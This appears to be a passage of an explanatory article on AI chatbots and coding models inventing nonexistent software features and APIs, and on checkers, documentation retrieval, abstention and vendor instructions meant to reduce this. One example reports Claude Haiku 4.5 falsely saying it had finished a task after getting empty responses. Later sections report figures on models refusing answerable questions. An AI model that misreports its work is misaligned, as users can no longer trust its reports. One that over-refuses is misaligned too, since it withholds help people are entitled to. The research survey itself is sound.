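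The tools flagged between 14% and 85% of the library hallucinations, depending on the model and the tasks. Some of these detections were luck, because a tool can flag a program for a reason unrelated to the hallucination. The researchers examined a sample of 600 failures by hand. In one set of tasks, the two type checkers flagged 57% of the failures, but only 38% for the right reason. They flagged 19% in another set, with 4% for the right reason, and 23% in the third, with 10% for the right reason.

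They also estimated that a better tool of this kind could catch at most 48.5% to 77% of the failures, depending on the tasks. The low end of that range is partly due to flaws in the tests. In two of the three sets, vague task descriptions caused more than a third of the supposed hallucinations. One common fault was to ask for a function that took a "dataset" without saying which of two formats it meant, so a model that chose the other format was counted as hallucinating even though it had invented nothing.

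After a checker finds an invented feature, the code still has to be repaired. When the researchers gave the faulty code and the checker's report to OpenAI's o3-mini, more of the programs ran. In one of the three sets of tasks, nonexistent library features became a much smaller share of the remaining errors. In the second, their share hardly changed for the three larger models, and in the third it rose for all three small models.

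A stricter method, constrained decoding, stops the model from writing an invalid name by rejecting any token that the grammar doesn't allow, so the model has to choose another. This made invented features less common in six of nine comparisons, but the share of correct programs also fell in six of nine. One reason is that the descriptions inside libraries are incomplete, so the grammar forbids some real features. In one example, the grammar kept a model from giving a plotting function a parameter that the function doesn't accept. The model then used only real parameters, but it still didn't draw the plot horizontally as the task required. The method also added about 12 seconds to each response.

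Checking works better with a complete list. Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Inspector*, used the official specification of Android's public classes, constants and methods, which comes with Android's development tools in a form that programs can read. They asked two open models to replace retired calls with current ones in 51 pieces of code, then looked for two tiers of invented symbols:

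- Atomic inventions are names that don't exist, such as the constant `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`.
- Scope-bound inventions are methods that the object in question doesn't have, even if another object does. In the same piece of code, the model called `setStreamType` on an object that builds audio settings, but that method belongs to an older audio manager.

The tool finds the second kind by following a chain of calls from left to right and looking up the type of object each call returns. There were 53 scope-bound inventions and 27 atomic ones. The tool caught 73% of one model's hallucinations and 90% of the other's, with no false alarms. It missed some invented methods that shared a name with a real one but took different parameters. GPT-5 mini, which judged the same code without the specification, caught 67% and 56%, and between a third and a half of its warnings were wrong. These figures are rough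 because they come from only 51 tasks, but the advantage of a definitive list is clear.

### Why menus have no such check

Checking names against even a perfect list would miss many inventions. In the benchmark of impossible requests, Dasu and colleagues found that 47% of the hallucinations involved installing, importing or calling something nonexistent, which a name check could flag. Another 43% used only real code but included a false claim about it. A model can also give a real name that belongs to unrelated software. One model recommended the Python package `pywfm` for reading files from an oscilloscope, but `pywfm` is a machine learning tool from 2015.

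Closed applications usually have no published list of their menu items. Android's developers have to publish exact names because other people's programs depend on them. Few programs depend on the wording of a menu, so a company can change it in any release and vary it by edition, operating system and language.

A company could still export such a list, since its program has to contain the words it displays. Checking answers against the list would catch a made-up command but not a made-up capability, such as the claim that a real Import command opens projects from a rival's program. A checker would also have to find claims made in ordinary prose, such as "you can bring your old projects across," which contains no name to look up.

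### Giving the model documentation

A model that reads the documentation first has less need to guess. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) built a system that identifies the libraries a task needs and searches the web for their official documentation. It then prompts the model to use the import statements and examples it finds. Next, the system compiles the code, installs missing packages and compares the result with the documentation. If it finds a problem, it sends the code back for correction.

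They tested it with five models on 300 tasks involving libraries that change quickly, such as LangChain. Library errors of all kinds fell by 38% to 55%. Invented libraries fell by about half overall:

| Model | Invented libraries, no help | With documentation and checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31 | 13 |
| Qwen3 | 37 | 18 |
| Mistral | 20 | 13 |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 21 |

Documentation reduced errors the most. With DeepSeek-V3, the full system made 114 library errors, compared with 177 without the documentation and 149 without the final comparison. Some errors remained because the documentation lacked detail about a particular function, so this approach helps least with poorly documented software, where help is most needed.

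Documentation helps most when it tells the model something new. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in business software, includes requests about Hubs, a feature of the file-storage service Box that was probably too recent for the models' training data. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 had no documentation and tried to use another Box feature, Collections, instead. It got empty responses and reported that it had finished the task. Given the right documentation page, it used the correct commands and succeeded. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) likewise found current API documentation critical for producing code that runs.

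However, models don't always follow the information in their prompts. *When LLMs Lag Behind* tested 11 older models on 270 recent changes to Python libraries. When the prompt contained only a short description of the change, 42.55% of the programs that tried to use the changed function ran. Adding its full documentation raised this to 66.36%. Asking the models to reason first and then check their own code against the documentation raised it again, to about 74%.

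With all this help, the models rarely invented a substitute for a new function. They failed to use the new function in 19 of 1,067 answers, and made up another one in about 12 of those. But 781 of the programs that did use it still failed to run. The models gave it the wrong parameters in 27% of these failures and misunderstood what it did in 16%. Documentation largely stopped the models from getting the function's name wrong, but was less effective at preventing mistakes about its parameters and behaviour.

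### Pages that are wrong or don't mention the feature

Giving a model documentation can also make it less accurate. In CloudAPIBench, GPT-4o's accuracy on common functions fell sharply when half the pages it received were the wrong ones. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) found a similar effect on general-knowledge questions. The model's accuracy was 83.7% with no retrieved text and about six points lower when it had to answer only from passages found by a search. For example, it could name Colin Kaepernick's football team from memory, but replied that it had too little information when the passages didn't mention the team. The two conditions used different instructions, so the comparison isn't exact.

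The model abstained in all 147 runs when the researchers supplied true passages on unrelated subjects, as a support bot should when it finds nothing useful. But restricting the model to the supplied passages also makes false passages dangerous. A chatbot that retrieved one of the OpenCage tutorials could repeat its false claim and appear to have a source for it.

Searching the manual for a missing feature usually returns pages that are relevant but don't say whether the feature exists. If someone asks how to generate captions in the editor, the search will probably find pages about titles, sound and subtitle files. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* that this kind of search always returns the closest passages it has, even when none contains the answer.

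The researchers gave 12 open models 300 questions with enough evidence to answer them and 300 without, and told the models to reply "unanswerable" if the evidence didn't contain the answer. Much of the insufficient evidence was on the right subject but lacked a necessary fact. The table shows the results for six of the models.

| Model | Answered without enough evidence | Refused despite enough evidence |
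|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 0.3% |
| Zephyr 7B | 82.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 27.0% |
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% |

Even the most careful model answered 40% of the questions it should have declined. So retrieval won't stop a small model from inventing a captions command, and telling it to abstain only partly helps. These models are much weaker than the best current ones, which may do better.

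Chen, Hua and Xiao propose a separate checker that reads the question and the passages before the model answers. It tests whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any of them offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates them as sufficient together. Given a sufficient and an insufficient case, it ranked the sufficient one higher 84% of the time, compared with 78% for a leading commercial model and 50% for guessing. It took about 37 milliseconds per question. They tested it on encyclopedia articles and invented news stories, so its accuracy on software manuals is unknown.

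A checker like this can show that the passages don't answer the question, but not that the feature is missing. To conclude that, a model also needs to know how thorough the documentation is, as the earlier captions example illustrated. A support bot that had searched the whole manual could reasonably reply that the program probably can't generate captions. A bot that sees only the three closest passages can't tell whether the rest of the manual mentions them.

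### Letting the model try the product

A model that can operate a program can check whether a menu item exists. Error messages similarly helped the coding agent Claude Code correct its unit tests. Many programs don't give such clear feedback, so the model has to work out what the software does from how it behaves.

*Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (Ashok, Thomason and May, 2026) tested whether models could work out what 741 Python functions did with their names and code hidden. A model received two examples of a function's input and output, then tried inputs of its own until it was ready to describe the function. Claude-4-Opus, the best model, described more than 45% of the functions poorly. Most models did no better with these experiments than with the two examples alone.

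The researchers used an AI agent to classify the failures of the three strongest models. Hallucination accounted for only 0.7%. In 48.7% the model had tried too few inputs, and in 43.3% it had accepted a hypothesis that its own results contradicted. In one case, Claude-4-Opus entered "ABC" and the function returned False, but the model still concluded that the function returns True for any text with an uppercase letter. The function returns True only if a lowercase letter comes directly before an uppercase one.

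The 0.7% covers only made-up test results, so it leaves out errors like the false description of the uppercase function, which would count as an invented capability here. Strong models seldom make up test results, but they often draw the wrong conclusion from real ones or stop looking too soon. The low figure therefore doesn't show that trying a product nearly eliminates inventions.

This matters for applications because one failed attempt rarely proves that a feature is missing. A command may be greyed out because no clip is selected, or absent because it requires the paid edition. A chatbot could also click Import, see a file window open and conclude that the application accepts project files from a rival program, although it would have to import one to find out.

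Training can improve this. Ashok and colleagues rewarded models for choosing informative inputs and for continuing while their description was still wrong. A second copy of the model, given the correct description, judged each step. After this training, Qwen3-8B scored about as well as GPT-5 mini, though that score was still low.

### More abstention, fewer answers

Abstaining prevents inventions but risks losing correct answers. In a test of 50 questions, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that instructing GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to abstain when they lacked evidence reduced their hallucination rate to zero. Both models refused 10% of the questions they could have answered. That 10% is only a handful of questions, and both models are now old.

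Declining more questions can apparently reduce hallucination without reducing the number of sound answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave sound answers to 38.8% of the questions. Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama declined to answer about 31% and Gemma fewer than 3%. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious still, each declining about half of the questions. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model which abstains should at least tell people where they could find the answer. For a question about importing files, that could be the relevant page of the software's manual.

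The models in the benchmark of impossible requests almost never refused a solvable one, so they had plenty of room to be more cautious. Dasu and colleagues suggest asking a model whether a request is possible before asking it for code, or withholding the code if the model expresses doubt, which would stop hedged compliance. Users can apply the first suggestion by asking "Does this program generate captions?" before "How do I generate captions?" Jung and Gonen's results support this, as models recognised more invented names when asked whether they existed. The extra question takes a few seconds, but it won't help much if the model has almost no information about the program.

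Longer reasoning is a form of caution that takes more compute. MiniMax-M3 hit its token limit on 28 of the benchmark's requests, some of them solvable. When the researchers raised the limit eightfold, to 131,072 tokens, the model finished 23 of them but used all its tokens on the other five without answering.

### Instructions about the maker's own products

Anthropic publishes *system prompts*, the instructions it gives its Claude chatbots, including what they may say about its products. The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 lists some facts about the products, after which Claude's "product knowledge ends here". According to the prompt, Claude has no access to the documentation and doesn't explain how to use the application. If someone asks how to do something in the application, Claude should say that it doesn't know and point them to the support site. The prompts for earlier models contain nearly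 the same rule.

The rule suits a product that changes often, because even a correct memory of a menu may be out of date. The drawback is that Claude sends people elsewhere for directions it might have known. According to *Claude Opus 4.7*, an unofficial copy of another set of instructions, that version of Claude searches Anthropic's documentation before answering. This helps people more if the chatbot has a search tool, but it brings back the problem of pages that don't mention the feature.

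Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well either approach works. Both apply only to Anthropic's products, so they don't help someone asking about an obscure video editor. Another instruction could also work against them. Willison notes that the Fable 5.1 instructions tell Claude to keep caveats brief and devote most of a reply to the main answer. In the experiment by Chen, Lin and colleagues, asking models to leave out extra commentary made them accept more false premises. Asking for brief caveats is a milder request, so the effect may be smaller.

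### Documenting what a product cannot do

A company can reduce the uncertainty by stating plainly what its product can't do. This should help any chatbot that searches the documentation, because the search can then find the answer. It is less certain to help a model that relies on its weights. ChatGPT kept recommending OpenCage for phone lookups after OpenCage denied offering them. This is weak evidence, though, because the denial may have come too late for the training data and several tutorials contradicted it.

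A company needs to list only the missing features that models are likely to invent, since it can't list everything its software lacks. Category priors mostly produce features that rival products have, so comparing the software with its rivals would suggest what to list. The company could also ask several chatbots how to do common tasks in its program and write down the features they invent. This would take an afternoon and would find inventions that users never report.

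The form of the documentation also matters. The search system that Majdoub and colleagues built keeps import statements and short code examples but discards explanatory text, so it could drop a sentence saying that a library can't do something. A short example labelled as unsupported, with the correct alternative beside it, would be more likely to be kept. Instant's file of rules for coding assistants doesn't depend on search, but it only helps developers who add it to their projects. Complete parameter lists would also help, since many errors came from gaps in library descriptions. All this text needs updating with each release, or it will become another source of outdated instructions.

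### Building what models expect

The remaining option is to build the invented feature, as Soundslice and Instant did. Drawing on Instant's experience, Niki argues that because models suggest what most developers would try first, a company can use a chatbot to see its product as a newcomer would, at any time and without recruiting testers. He doubts that most products need an unusual API, and thinks the obvious design may usually be best. Sloan's account supports Niki's argument, because he would have guessed the same three nonexistent Ruby methods as Claude.

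Niki also gives the main objection, that models won't understand a design that is new and unique. Their guesses come from existing products and don't reflect whether an unfamiliar design is worth learning, so a company that follows them will make its product more like its rivals'. If many companies do this, the category prior will become stronger, and chatbots will give even more false instructions for the next unusual product.

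When a company builds a feature that a chatbot invented, as Soundslice did to Holovaty's discomfort, it pays for someone else's mistake and gives the chatbot's developer less reason to correct it. A chatbot's invention also isn't reliable evidence of demand, because ChatGPT may have created some of the demand for Soundslice's importer by writing tablature for people.

The case for adding what a model invents is strongest for names. Instant could add `create` without taking anything away from developers who used `update`. A new capability is a bigger commitment because the company has to maintain it for years, so an importer built in a few hours may need much more work later. Adding one makes sense if the company would have wanted it anyway, as Holovaty apparently did. OpenCage couldn't add the invented phone lookup because it was impossible to build.
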